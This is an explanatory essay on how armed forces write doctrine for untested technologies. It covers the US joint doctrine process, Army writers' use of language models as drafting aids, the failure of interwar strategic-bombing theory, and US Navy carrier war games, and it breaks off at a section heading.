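# How Militaries Write Doctrine for Unproven Technologies, and What This Means for Military AI

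## What is military doctrine, and how is it written?

Military doctrine is the officially approved teaching on how armed forces should fight and operate. Staff officers write it, senior commanders sign it, and schools and units train by it. It covers supply, personnel and purchasing as well as combat. It guides judgement but does not replace it. On 1 January 2019, the officer in charge of US joint doctrine (doctrine for two or more armed services acting together) set wording that describes doctrine as "official advice" and makes the commander's judgement paramount in all situations. The notice appears on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's web page, *Joint Doctrine Home*.

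Most doctrine grows out of experience, and a new technology arrives with little or none. Armed forces have had to decide how to use bombers, aircraft carriers, radar, helicopters and battlefield nuclear weapons before any war had properly tested them. They now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI). A force with good equipment can still lose if its doctrine is wrong. In May 1940 the French and British armies in France had more tanks than the Germans, many of them excellent. But the French army taught a tightly controlled, step-by-step attack, updated from the methods of 1918, while the Germans stressed initiative and the quick use of unexpected gaps. In *Technology and Military Doctrine*, a collection of essays and lectures, the historian and retired US Air Force general I. B. Holley (2004) attributes the French defeat to faulty doctrine. Doctrine alone seems unlikely to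 explain the outcome of a whole campaign, but a shortage of tanks was not the cause.

### Doctrine and the words around it

Holley complained that military writers, including the compilers of the official US dictionary, confused doctrine with related terms. He illustrated the difference with an example from the First World War, when pilots who had just put machine guns on their aircraft found it very hard to hit a fast target from a moving platform. One of them might have reasoned that if he approached from directly behind, the enemy would be less likely to see him and the target would not slide across his sights. His idea would then be a concept, which is an unproven idea about how forces might fight in future, put forward for testing. Other pilots tried it, added height and the sun at their backs, and shot down more aircraft. Instructors started to teach the method informally, and it became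 doctrine when the authorities printed it in an official manual.

The same attack shows how doctrine relates to the other terms. A government's policy might be to keep fighting beside its allies until the enemy leaves their territory. A strategy to serve that policy might be to win control of the air over one stretch of the front, so that the army's observation aircraft can work there. Doctrine covers only the means of achieving such ends. If an ally changes sides, the strategy may collapse overnight, but attacking out of the sun will still work. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) sit below doctrine and give detailed instructions for particular tasks, such as how steeply to dive in a given aircraft, at what range to open fire, and which part of the sky the second pilot watches. Holley adds one more term, the principle, which here is surprise. Electronic sensors may make the approach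 from the sun ineffective, and writers would then have to change the doctrine, but surprise would still be valuable.

Another definition of "concept" is common in the US Army. *In Search of a 21st-Century Joint Warfighting Concept*, published in War on the Rocks, takes it from General Donn Starry, who wrote some forty years earlier that concepts describe capabilities that do not yet exist but might solve a military problem. Holley's pilot, by contrast, already had his aircraft and his gun but lacked proof that the method worked. Holley's usage is more helpful for technologies that forces have already bought but do not yet know how to use.

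### Why it lags behind weapons

In Holley's account, sound doctrine comes from a process much like science. Writers collect recorded cases, compare them to see what has usually worked, then look for cases that do not fit and ask why. They test a draft on critics, in a journal or at a conference, before it becomes official. Holley considered good records important because people who live through a fight often cannot say afterwards what happened. He thought a well-documented exercise could teach more than a badly documented battle.

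Doctrine of this kind has to come after the weapon, but people have long complained that it comes far too late. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan explained the delay in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890), in a passage that Holley quotes at length. Mahan argued that one or two energetic people can improve a weapon, but a change in tactics has to overcome "the inertia of a conservative class". His remedy was to study carefully what each new weapon can and cannot do. He had little hope that military men in general would do this, and thought that the one who did would go into battle with a great advantage.

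Holley built a 1978 lecture around this passage, but he blamed the lag less on generals who resist novelty than on a widespread failure to understand how to generalise from evidence. The US Army had plenty of organisations working on doctrine, and he found regulations that named who was responsible, but very little on how those people should gather or analyse information. A few years later he added that contractors push new hardware on the armed forces because they profit from it, while nobody profits from doctrine. The work therefore falls to a handful of staff officers with other duties and, by his account, poor prospects of promotion.

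Holley's own examples fit Mahan's explanation at least as well. By the time of the American Civil War, rifled weapons with ranges of up to a thousand yards had made the cavalry charge close to suicidal. Union army medical records from that war cover tens of thousands of bullet wounds but only 18 authenticated sword injuries. Lord Roberts, the British commander in chief, later ordered his cavalry to give up the lance and prepare to fight on foot. Cavalry officers did not want to accept the evidence, and the British cavalry manual of 1907 still held that the rifle could not replace the speed of the horse and the terror of cold steel. Holley also describes a Royal Navy captain who refused to pass on a lieutenant's improvement to the gunnery controls because the admiral had approved the existing ones and might take it as criticism. Better procedures would not have helped either service much unless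 somebody senior was willing to accept the result. Still, a doctrine staff has much more control over its procedures than over the temperament of senior officers.

Written doctrine can also follow a new weapon within a decade. Sir William Congreve, who developed a war rocket for the British from 1805, published a booklet in 1814 that covered tactics for rocket volleys, crew training, equipment and a cost comparison with ordinary artillery. But by then the British had fired his rockets in several battles, and he could draw on that experience.

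### Writing without experience

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), the manual that governs the writing of joint publications, requires US joint doctrine to rest on extant capabilities, meaning the forces and equipment that exist now. This makes sense because commanders should not plan around weapons that nobody can issue. But troops may have a new device before there is any experience with it to distil into doctrine. This can also affect planning, training and readiness reports, because US forces use an official list of joint tasks for all three. That list also rests on extant capabilities, and every task on it must cite a joint publication, so a new way of fighting that no publication covers has no obvious place on it.

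Holley accepted extrapolation beyond experience only where doctrine writers had no choice, and gave nuclear weapons as his example. In other cases, writers can use several substitutes for combat experience, though all are flawed.

Analogy takes the least effort. It can suggest what to try and what to ask, but it cannot show that the writer has picked the right comparison. When the US Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909, it assigned the machine to the Signal Corps, the branch that handled communications. Signal officers naturally saw it as a tool for gathering information. In 1920 the Army took delivery of 1,000 observation aircraft, but only 112 fighters and 20 bombers. Holley thinks the cavalry would have been a better home, since it already had doctrine for scouting, screening and deep raids, though cavalrymen did not want a machine that frightened their horses. Both comparisons were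 reasonable for an aircraft that could barely lift a load, and reasoning alone could not have settled in 1909 which was better.

Technical trials are a good way to find out whether a device works and to measure its range, speed and accuracy, but they usually leave out the other arms and an enemy who adapts. They can also lead a military to reject a good idea, because early models break down and observers tend to blame the idea rather than the model. Holley warned against confusing a trial with a demonstration, in which the organisers plan every move beforehand and the commander has nothing to decide.

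A war game is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions and no real forces move. Games are good for showing how commanders might choose under pressure and for finding options that nobody had considered. They cannot show whether a weapon would hit or a tired unit would hold its position, because the organisers have to supply those answers themselves. Holley thought the analysis after a game probably mattered more than the play. His main complaint was that staffs often could not do this analysis because nobody had written down what happened.

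Exercises put real forces in the field, usually against a simulated enemy, and test movement, communications and supply in a way no wargame can. But the two sides don't fire on each other, so umpires decide who has won, and they may judge by existing doctrine. One criticised George Patton, later a famous US tank commander, for not massing his tanks as doctrine required, when Patton was trying out wide sweeps around the enemy's flank. Deference to rank also distorts results. At a British fleet exercise watched by King George V, the gunners kept missing a radio-controlled target aircraft, so its operator deliberately crashed it into the sea to keep the king from seeing it fly through the fleet unharmed.

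Other countries' wars are the only substitute for a military's own war experience that involves real fighting. But outsiders see only part of what happened, often through translated accounts, and can easily explain away evidence that does not suit them. European military writers, for example, blamed cavalry's failures against rapid-fire weapons on poor leadership, which let them keep their doctrine.

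### The US joint process since November 2025

On 13 November 2025 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction that sets policy for joint doctrine (CJCSI 5120.02G) and a manual that gives the working procedure (CJCSM 5120.01D). The Joint Education and Doctrine Division runs the process. It belongs to J-7, the part of the Joint Staff responsible for developing the force. For each publication, the division appoints a Joint Staff directorate as sponsor and a lead agent as main author. The lead agent may be a service, a regional command or another headquarters. The division can add technical reviewers where the subject needs them. A full revision nominally takes 300 days.

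1. Before the clock starts, the sponsor, the lead agent and the reviewers assess the current publication, decide what needs to change and draw up a table of contents.
2. The division circulates a plan for the revision, the program directive, for 28 days. After a working group has gone through the comments, the chief of the Joint Doctrine Branch signs the plan.
3. The writing team has 90 days to produce a draft.
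4. Review of the draft normally takes another 120 days. The services, commands and agencies have 60 of them to comment. The sponsor then proposes to accept, modify or reject each comment, and a joint working group takes up the serious ones.
5. Editors turn the group's decisions into a final text. Lawyers and the sponsoring directorate review it, and it goes for signature.

The voting members are the Joint Staff, the services (including the Coast Guard), the National Guard Bureau and the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run operations. Support agencies also take part, but they vote only when they are lead agent or technical reviewer for the publication. Members settle most questions by discussion, but any voting member can call a vote, and J-7 breaks ties. An absent voting member counts as agreeing unless it objects in writing. An organisation formally opposes a passage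 by filing a "critical" comment with a memo from a general, an admiral or a civilian of equal rank. Without the memo, the comment is downgraded one level. A member that loses can appeal, ultimately to the Joint Chiefs.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs normally signs only the first volume of the top publication, JP 1. For most others, the head of the sponsoring directorate approves the text and the director of J-7 signs it on the Chairman's behalf. Smaller changes go through a shorter approval process.

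| Route | Used for | Time | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full revision | A whole publication | Nominally 300 days | Head of the sponsoring directorate; director of J-7 signs |
| 100-day change | A limited update, such as one procedure or an appendix | Nominally 100 days, with 30 for drafting and 30 for comment | Director of J-7 |
| Urgent change | Danger to personnel, a serious operational limitation, or a sudden shift in priorities or senior guidance | About six weeks if each step takes its normal allowance | Director of J-7 or a delegated deputy |
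| Administrative change | Spelling, punctuation and format | No fixed period | Chief of the doctrine division |
| Joint doctrine note | Temporary cover for a gap | Normally 100 days | A colonel or equivalent in the proposing organisation; director of J-7 signs |

These procedures are much more extensive than what Holley found in 1978, but they give little guidance on how to weigh evidence. The assessment may draw on exercises, experiments, lessons learned and concepts, and reviewers should support their comments with evidence or precedent, but participants decide for themselves how much a war game should count against a field trial. Holley also wanted manuals to include their evidence so that an instructor could retrace the reasoning. Joint publications have no footnotes in the main text, apart from the occasional copyrighted vignette, so a soldier who doubts a passage has no direct way to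 find out whether it came from experience in a campaign or a compromise in a working group.

### Room for what is not yet proven

A joint doctrine note is a stopgap without the authority of doctrine, and it may deal with emerging capabilities as well as existing ones. Any member of the doctrine community can propose one with the endorsement of a colonel or equivalent, and the voting members decide on it at a planning conference, usually held twice a year. The division checks each note every year, after which the content can move into a joint publication or the division can withdraw the note. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still expect a note to have some practical basis. The model proposal in the manual, for example, describes a staff arrangement that a command had already used in planning and in two exercises over 18 months. The US Air Force used a doctrine note of its own for its guidance on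 AI.

The 2025 revision also lets doctrine publications include material that experience cannot yet support. A "futures chapter" can describe how the operating environment may change and what challenges that may bring, and an appendix can record "emerging practices" that are still taking shape among the forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include both in their description of joint doctrine, in the same paragraph that bases it on existing capabilities. The arrangement is sensible but carries a risk. Holley pointed out that the doctrine in soldiers' heads often differs from the approved text, and a hurried reader may not notice where the tested teaching ends and the forecast begins when both appear in the same signed publication.

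A concept has to be validated through testing before it can become doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count validated concepts among the proper foundations of doctrine, along with lessons from operations and exercises. The writing team can add a validated concept to a scheduled revision, or a member can propose it as a 100-day change or, if no publication covers the subject, as a new publication. The proposed text then goes through the same votes and signatures as any other. Reviewers can also cite a validated concept to support a comment on someone else's draft. Testing is the slow part of the process. The War on the Rocks analysts found that the services' concepts for fighting China or Russia were still little more than working hypotheses, and that each service had started from different assumptions about the war. They wanted repeated trials with real forces under the regional commands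 before anyone relied on the results.

### Language models as drafting assistants

By February 2026, some US Army doctrine writers were using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in their work. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), an article from the Army's public affairs staff, describes the effort at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Every writer there gets basic training, and each division is to have one expert user. The directorate is adding the methods to its course for new authors and wants a purpose-built tool. One program already searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could take a new author days. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer, also uses a model to help him start a draft. It once produced three paragraphs for him, and he kept one sentence.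 Stenson calls the changes so far small, and McMahan speaks of "shaving at the margins".

McMahan also gave an interview for Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, which describes the use of AI closest to the core of doctrine writing. McMahan gives the AI 10, 20 or 30 reports at a time and asks what they have in common. The databases include weekly reports from specialists who follow the war in Ukraine. The doctrine writers began with CamoGPT, at first the only tool with access to controlled but unclassified material, and now also use versions of commercial models on a platform run by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025). Asking AI for similarities makes the first half of Holley's method much faster. The second half is to look for the case that does not fit, which a writer who asks only for similarities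 will not find.

McMahan told Task & Purpose that the models' most common error is inventing a source, such as a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones that does not exist. The writers check what the models produce and then take the passages to subject experts. Richard Creed, who heads the directorate, has ruled that humans will review every line for accuracy. How well this works depends on who does the reviewing. Stenson reports that a model once based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the mistake only because they happened to be an expert on the subject.

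## Why did the interwar theory of strategic bombing fail in combat?

Airmen had very little experience with long-range bombers when they began to write doctrine for them. Raids on cities and factories in the First World War had been small, and no aircraft of the 1920s could carry a heavy load deep into an enemy country. In the United States, this work was done by the Air Corps Tactical School, the Army's college for air officers, which was based at Maxwell Field in Alabama from 1931. Its instructors came to believe that strategic bombing, meaning attacks on a country's industry and transport rather than on its forces in the field, could win a war by itself.

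From 1935 the school taught this theory in full. It assumed that a modern economy depends on a few vital points, that bombers can hit those points from high altitude in daylight, that they can get there without fighter escort, and that the damage will break the enemy's ability or will to fight. In combat, unescorted bombers could not keep flying deep into Germany. The other assumptions held up better, but only when the bombing involved far more bombs, aircraft and time than the school had expected.

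### Choosing the targets

When Major Donald Wilson took over the school's main air course in 1933, its texts were vague about what bombers should hit. Wilson had worked for American railways as a civilian and knew that the loss of a few links could stop a whole network. He thought other industries might be just as fragile. The instructors found an example in American aircraft production, much of which had stalled for lack of a specialised propeller spring made by a single firm. Historians call the resulting theory the industrial web. It held that industries depend on each other so closely that the loss of one key product or service stops many others. From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle* prefers the school's own term, "national structure", because the instructors also wanted to affect the army and the population through industry. They struggled, however, to show how one effect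 would lead to the next.

The evidence for the theory came from the United States. The school had no economists and no money to hire any, so Major Muir Fairchild and Major Robert Webster studied American industry themselves and assumed that the industry of any other great power would be similar. The propeller spring example showed that an industry can have a bottleneck, but not how long the bottleneck would last once a government at war assigned its best managers to get around it.

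In August 1941 four former instructors, Harold George, Kenneth Walker, Haywood Hansell and Laurence Kuter, turned the theory into a plan for war against Germany. *Victory Plan (Part B)* (1941), usually known as AWPD-1, lists 154 targets: 50 power stations, 47 points in the rail and canal systems, 27 synthetic oil plants, and 30 factories making aircraft or the light metals used in them. The planners expected that the loss of 40 per cent of Germany's generating capacity, combined with the attacks on oil and transport, would "in all probability" cause a collapse.

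### How many bombs does one hit take?

The school's graduates could work out the force they needed for each target. Suppose that each bomb has a chance *p* of hitting and that the bombs are independent of each other. The chance that one bomb misses is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* bombs all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A commander who wants a chance *P* of at least one hit therefore needs

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

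bombs, rounded up. To take two purely illustrative cases, for a 90 per cent chance of a hit he needs 230 bombs if *p* is 0.01, and 1,151 if *p* is 0.002. When *p* is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of bombs, so everything depends on how well the planner knows *p*.

The Air Corps manual *Tactics and Technique of Air Attack* (1940) shows how to get *p* from practice records. Its basic measure is the probable error, the median distance by which bombs miss. In one example, aircraft at 16,000 feet attack a canal lock 100 feet wide and 800 feet long, flying across its width. At that height the probable error is 142 feet along the line of flight and 182 feet to either side. From these figures, the manual's tables give a chance of 0.188 that a bomb falls within the lock's width and 0.862 that it falls within its length. Multiplying the two gives a *p* of 0.162. For a 90 per cent chance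 of at least one hit, the manual's chart gives 13 bombs, almost exactly the number the formula gives.

The planners assumed a smaller target for Germany, a 100-foot square, and a height of 20,000 feet. Using practice results from the second half of 1940, they calculated *p* at 0.012 and the requirement at 220 aircraft, counting one bomb per aircraft to be cautious. (The formula gives 191, and they did not explain the difference.) To allow for the enemy, they used what they admitted was "only a smattering of facts", mainly 15 British attacks on a single target, which suggested that errors in combat were about 2.25 times those in practice. Because bombs scatter in two directions, the force has to grow with the square of the error, or about five times. AWPD-1 therefore set aside 30 missions by a group of 36 aircraft, 1,080 flights in all, for every target on the list. Because the plan allowed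 for larger errors in combat, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2008) rejects the charge that the boast about dropping a bomb into a pickle barrel misled the planners.

The first American raids seemed to support the planners' assumptions. *AWPD 42 Tab C* (1942), the bombing-accuracy annex to the following year's plan, puts the average error over occupied Europe at about 1,000 feet. When converted with the manual's factors, this error is within a few per cent of what AWPD-1 had allowed. But the sample was small, and results for individual raids ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. Many of the targets, such as the railway yards at Rouen, were also close enough to England for British fighters to escort the bombers.

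Later results were much worse. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945, reprinted 1987), the official inquiry into the bombing, found that over the whole war only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The planners' figures implied that more than half would. If the misses followed the bell curve that the manual assumes, the Survey's result implies that *p* was about 0.0007 for a 100-foot square, and that the requirement was about three times what AWPD-1 had allowed, even after AWPD-1 corrected for combat.

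| Basis | Chance that one bomb hits (*p*) | Bombs for a 90% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Canal lock from 16,000 feet, practice errors (*Tactics and Technique of Air Attack*) | 0.162 | 13 |
| 100-foot square from 20,000 feet, practice errors (AWPD-1) | 0.012 | 220 in the plan, 191 by the formula |
| Same target, errors 2.25 times larger (AWPD-1) | about 0.0024 | 1,080 in the plan, about 970 by the formula |
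| Same target, accuracy as in the Survey | about 0.0007 | about 3,240 by the formula |

The last row is only a rough guide, because bombs in combat did not hit or miss independently. In the manual's lock example, each crew aims its own bomb. Over Germany, enemy fighters forced the bombers into tight formations, which dropped their bombs in a pattern. If the pattern was off target, most of the bombs missed together, so adding aircraft did not help as much as the formula implies. The Survey also blamed cloud, smoke screens, anti-aircraft fire and hurried training for the inaccuracy. The school had counted on both accuracy and protection, but flying high and in formation made the bombers safer and their bombing less accurate.

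The British had already found out how misleading crews' own reports could be. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had given up daylight raids on German industry because of its losses and switched to bombing at night. In 1941 David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared 633 photographs taken by bombers on night raids in June and July with what their crews said they had hit. Among aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in ten over the hazy industrial Ruhr, and one in fifteen on moonless nights. The Butt Report counted anything within five miles as a success, but hitting a power station required far greater accuracy, so switching to night bombing could not have saved the American theory.

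### Flying without escorts

In the 1920s the school still expected fighters to protect bombers. That changed in the early 1930s, when new bombers became about as fast as the fighters in service. Lieutenant Kenneth Walker told his students that a determined air attack was almost impossible to stop once launched. The B-17, a four-engined bomber that first flew in 1935, outperformed every fighter the instructors knew of. Most instructors also thought that a fighter able to fly as far as a B-17 would be too heavy to fight well. They concluded that bombers would have to defend themselves with machine guns and close formation, and came to believe this would be enough.

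AWPD-1 gives a fair account of the evidence the war had produced by 1941. German fighters had intercepted B-17s in British service, and each time had been able to climb above the bombers and catch them. British fighters had driven German bombers out of the daylight sky over England. The planners blamed the German defeat on weak guns and armour, much as Europe's cavalrymen had blamed poor leadership for failed charges. In the bombers' favour, they could cite one British squadron that had lost two aircraft and supposedly shot down 22 fighters. They judged deep daylight raids feasible, but hedged by asking for an escort aircraft, a heavily armoured gunship that would stay beside the bombers. They wanted 13 for trials, in a plan that called for 6,860 bombers.

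The bombers' defence also depended on how well their gunners could shoot. Holley, then a sergeant who taught aerial gunnery, learned in early 1943 that the method he was teaching was faulty. Operational researchers, who used measurement and statistics to improve how forces use their equipment, had found the fault.

The decisive test came at Schweinfurt, where factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Almost every engine and vehicle needs bearings, so this was just the kind of target the school had looked for. On 17 August 1943, 200 B-17s attacked the town, and 36 of them did not return. On 14 October, 228 bombers went back. German fighters met them beyond the range of their escorts, and the Americans lost 62 aircraft, or 27 per cent, with another 138 damaged. At that rate, a force without replacements would have about 4 per cent of its aircraft left after ten missions. The Americans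 stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The P-51 Mustang, a single-seat, long-range fighter of the kind the school had thought impossible, arrived in December 1943. It could carry extra fuel in tanks under its wings and drop the tanks before a fight. Older P-47s also gained range. At first the escorts stayed close to the bombers, but early in 1944 commanders told them to go out and look for German fighters instead. The Americans claimed 1,115 German fighters in January, 1,118 in February and 1,217 in March. Such claims are usually too high, but the Germans also lost experienced pilots, and by spring their air force could no longer resist effectively. Its generals in France told the Survey that they had only 80 serviceable aircraft on the day of the Normandy landings.

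### What the bombs did to Germany

The Survey sent about 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted personnel into Germany behind the Allied armies. They inspected several hundred factories and towns, collected production records and questioned thousands of people, including most of the surviving political and military leaders. They could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory, and they could not separate the effects of different kinds of attack in the last months of the war, when everything was collapsing at once. But they could compare airmen's expectations with German records, and that comparison was far better evidence than either side had during the war.

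The records contradicted the school's idea of a quick collapse. After the first raid on Schweinfurt, bearing production there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. The Germans then appointed an official with sweeping powers, dispersed the work, used up stocks and redesigned equipment to take other bearings. By the autumn of 1944 output had recovered, and the Survey found no sign that essential war production had ever suffered. The attacks on aircraft factories had a similar result. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942, before the bombing of the factories began, and 39,807 in 1944. Bombs wrecked buildings much more easily than the machine tools inside them. Many German factories also worked only one shift and the country had not fully mobilised, so industry had plenty of spare capacity. The instructors could not have learned this from the American economy, which they had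 studied.

Wilson had hoped that bombing would make civilians demand peace. The Survey's interviewers questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found that raids lowered morale, night raids most of all. But most people kept going to work, and because they lived in a police state, they could not vote to end the war.

Bombing did work against oil, and this is the best argument for the bombers. AWPD-1 had listed the synthetic oil plants as targets from the start. The main campaign against them began in May 1944, after the escorts had beaten the German fighters, and the plants' monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. Production of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The Germans had to cut pilot training, and in early 1945 a force of 1,200 tanks on the Vistula ran out of fuel and was overrun. Explosives also became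 scarce because the same plants made much of the nitrogen used in them.

These results required repeated attacks. The largest plant, at Leuna, was back in partial production about ten days after the first raid. Bombers attacked it 22 times over a year, in 6,552 flights, and held its output to an average of 9 per cent of capacity. AWPD-1 had allowed 1,080 flights to destroy a target, plus an occasional smaller raid to prevent repairs. The instructors deserve credit for choosing oil, but by 1939 most of them had also taught that bombers could attack the economy without first defeating the enemy's air force. The oil campaign worked because the Allies had already defeated the German air force.

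Defenders of the bombing can fairly reply that the bombers helped to win the air battle, since German fighters had to fight to protect the factories. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) takes its title from the Survey's judgement that Allied air power was decisive in western Europe. That judgement covered support for armies and navies as well as strategic bombing, so it does not confirm the school's belief that bombers could win alone.

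### Why peacetime did not expose the errors

Selected crews practised bombing under favourable conditions, with nobody shooting back. The 1940 manual therefore told commanders to keep careful records, to practise in conditions as close to war as possible, and to allow separately for enemy action, which nobody could predict at the start of a war. A commander could look up his probable error to the nearest foot, but he still had to guess how many of his bombers would reach the target, which mattered more.

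Exercises were a poor test of whether bombers could get through, because they pitted new bombers against old fighters. In manoeuvres on the Pacific coast in 1933, the Air Corps used its latest bomber, the B-12, and an outdated fighter, the P-26. Captain Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, complained that the organisers had rigged the result. He recalled that after another exercise that year, an umpire decided that fighters could not intercept bombers and that developing them made little sense. Nobody in these exercises had radar, which Britain would build into a working air-defence system by the end of the decade. Bombers were expected to get through mainly because fighters without early warning would struggle to find them. American planners knew that the Germans were tracking aircraft by radio, but AWPD-1 still treated the escort fighter as something to try out later.

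The school also had an institutional reason to believe in the bomber. Army leaders expected it to train officers to support ground troops, and most senior commanders agreed with General John Pershing, who had led the American army in France, that an air force acting alone could not win a war. *The Tactical School* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) describes how the instructors taught that it could. The case for an air force independent of the Army was much stronger if bombers could defeat a country without help. This incentive probably made the instructors slower to look for faults in the theory, though it doesn't explain everything. Money was short, and in 1939 the Air Corps Board, a separate body, also concluded that a long-range fighter would not fight well.

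Official doctrine did little to check the theory either. The Army's General Staff never accepted it, and the Army's 1940 manual on air operations still tied bombing to the ground campaign. Air officers therefore justified their requests for B-17s as coastal defence and avoided the school's arguments. The theory spread through lectures to 60 or 70 students a year and entered a war plan in 1941 without being formally tested. Lieutenant Colonel Bruce McConnell, in a study of the doctrine, calls it "untested" and "unofficial", and writes that airmen later had to rescue it with new tactics and technology. In 1933 the school's commandant, John Curry, had asked for a centre where the Air Corps could test tactical ideas before units adopted them. The Army Air Forces opened one at Orlando, Florida, in October 1942, two months after American heavy bombers began their raids from England.

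## What have war games and exercises taught, and when have they misled?

In 1919 the US Navy knew roughly as little about aircraft carriers as the Army's airmen knew about long-range bombers. It had no carriers, and no two fleets had fought each other with them. But naval officers could test their ideas. Between the wars, students and staff at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played hundreds of war games, and from 1923 to 1940 the fleet held 21 large mock campaigns at sea, called Fleet Problems. The fleet tried out answers to questions raised in the games, and the results changed the Navy's ships and methods.

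In *Winning a Future War* (2018), the naval analyst Norman Friedman argues that the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that beat Japan. He told the Hoover Institution that he wrote the book at the Navy's request, but his "perhaps" is fair, because the games would have changed little without a fleet to check them and officials who acted on what the fleet found.

### From Newport to the fleet

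In a tactical game at Newport, players moved model ships across a floor marked in squares, while screens hid each side from the other. Umpires worked out the damage from tables. The opponent was usually Orange, the code name for Japan. Friedman describes rules for aircraft alone that covered bombing, torpedo attack, air combat, anti-aircraft fire, navigation and reliability. Many of the numbers were estimates, because nobody had fought a carrier battle. A game could still show what an admiral would have to worry about if the bombs hit.

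*Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) credits the college with disciplined work on carriers under two of its presidents, Rear Admirals William Sims and William Pratt. This work produced hypotheses that often framed the Fleet Problems. The first Fleet Problem, held off Panama in February 1923, had no carrier, so two battleships stood in for carriers and a single seaplane represented a whole air group. The seaplane reached the Panama Canal unopposed, dropped miniature bombs and theoretically destroyed a spillway. The exercise suggested that the defenders could easily miss an attack from the sea, although it provided no evidence of what real bombs would do.

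The Navy's first carrier, USS Langley, had entered service the year before. She was a converted coal ship, meant to be "no more than an experiment", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. She had no proper hangar, so the crew stored aircraft under the flight deck and moved them with overhead cranes. Early flight operations were very slow because the crew had to take each aircraft below before the next could land, which took even longer than on the British carrier Argus (Naval Gazing, 2025).

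Joseph Reeves was a surface officer who had been the first captain of the aircraft carrier Langley when she still carried coal. He then studied at the War College and ran its tactics department, where he learned from the games that the number of aircraft in the air at once mattered a great deal. In 1925 he took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft squadrons, based on Langley, which was then operating about eight aircraft. Reeves gave his pilots a long list of unanswered questions and made them find the answers by flying. They found that aircraft did not need the whole deck to land, as Defense Media Network describes. The crew could leave landed aircraft at the front of the deck, behind a barrier that stopped any aircraft that missed the arresting wires, and then push them all to the back for the next launch. Within a few years Langley was operating more than thirty aircraft.

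Reeves also let his pilots test themselves against the fleet. In October 1926, one fighter squadron dived almost vertically at the battleships as they left San Pedro, California. The ships' officers knew when the attack would come, but it still surprised them. Dive-bombing later became the Navy's most effective way to hit a moving ship.

The best-known test was Fleet Problem IX in January 1929, which put the Navy's two new large carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, on opposite sides. Pratt, who by then commanded the Battle Fleet, led the force attacking the Panama Canal. He let Saratoga make a wide sweep to the south with a single cruiser instead of keeping it with his battleships to scout for them and protect them. Before dawn on 26 January, Saratoga launched about 70 aircraft. They reached the canal soon after sunrise, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed two sets of locks. Defending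 forces then found Saratoga and "sank" it more than once.

The ruling on the locks was only as reliable as the umpires' guess about bombing accuracy, which nobody had tested under fire. But Saratoga physically crossed a large stretch of ocean and put 70 aircraft over a defended target, and the other side physically found her afterwards, so those results did not depend on the umpires' estimates. The following year, in Fleet Problem X, aircraft from Lexington surprised the two opposing carriers and put both out of action within minutes.

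*How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023) credits this combination of games and Fleet Problems with the shift from carriers that protected battleships to carriers that attacked on their own. Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, used the results in the early 1930s to win over other senior officers, but many admirals in 1941 still expected battleships to decide the war. Daniels acknowledges that the Pearl Harbor losses arguably forced the Navy to rely on carriers. The fleet also had so few carriers that it had not settled whether they should fight together or apart.

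### Why the side that strikes first gains so much

A battleship fires continuously and its damage builds up over time, while a carrier delivers most of its striking power at once, when its aircraft arrive together. The carrier then has to recover, refuel and rearm them, which may take hours, before it can strike again. Officers who had gamed this at Newport saw that a carrier attacked before it launched its aircraft might never get to use them.

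To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Blue has two carriers and Orange has three, and a full strike from one carrier puts one enemy carrier out of action. In each round, a side then loses one carrier for each enemy carrier that launches its aircraft, until it has none left.

| Who strikes first | Blue carriers left | Orange carriers left |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 3 |
| Neither, because the strikes cross in the air | 0 | 1 |
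| Blue | 1 | 1 |

In the last case, Blue finds the enemy first and disables two enemy carriers before they can launch. The third hits back and disables one of Blue's, leaving an even fight where Blue would otherwise have faced certain defeat.

In a battleship version of this fight, Blue has two ships, Orange has three, and each ship needs 30 minutes of firing to destroy an enemy ship. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that the stronger side in a steady exchange of this kind finishes with √(A² − B²) ships, where A and B are the starting numbers of the stronger and weaker sides. Orange would finish with about 2.2 ships' worth of strength. If Blue opens fire five minutes before Orange can reply, it removes a third of a ship's worth of strength, and Orange still finishes with about 1.8. The head start, which can decide a carrier battle, therefore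 makes little difference in a gun battle.

The carrier example leaves out misses, defending fighters and scouts that report the wrong position, but its conclusion holds as long as the defence cannot stop most of the strike. That conclusion explains why American officers wanted long-range scouting aircraft, large air groups and crews who could launch them quickly. In exchange, they accepted a serious risk of fire, because a deck crowded with fuelled and armed aircraft burns easily.

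### Why the British took a different course

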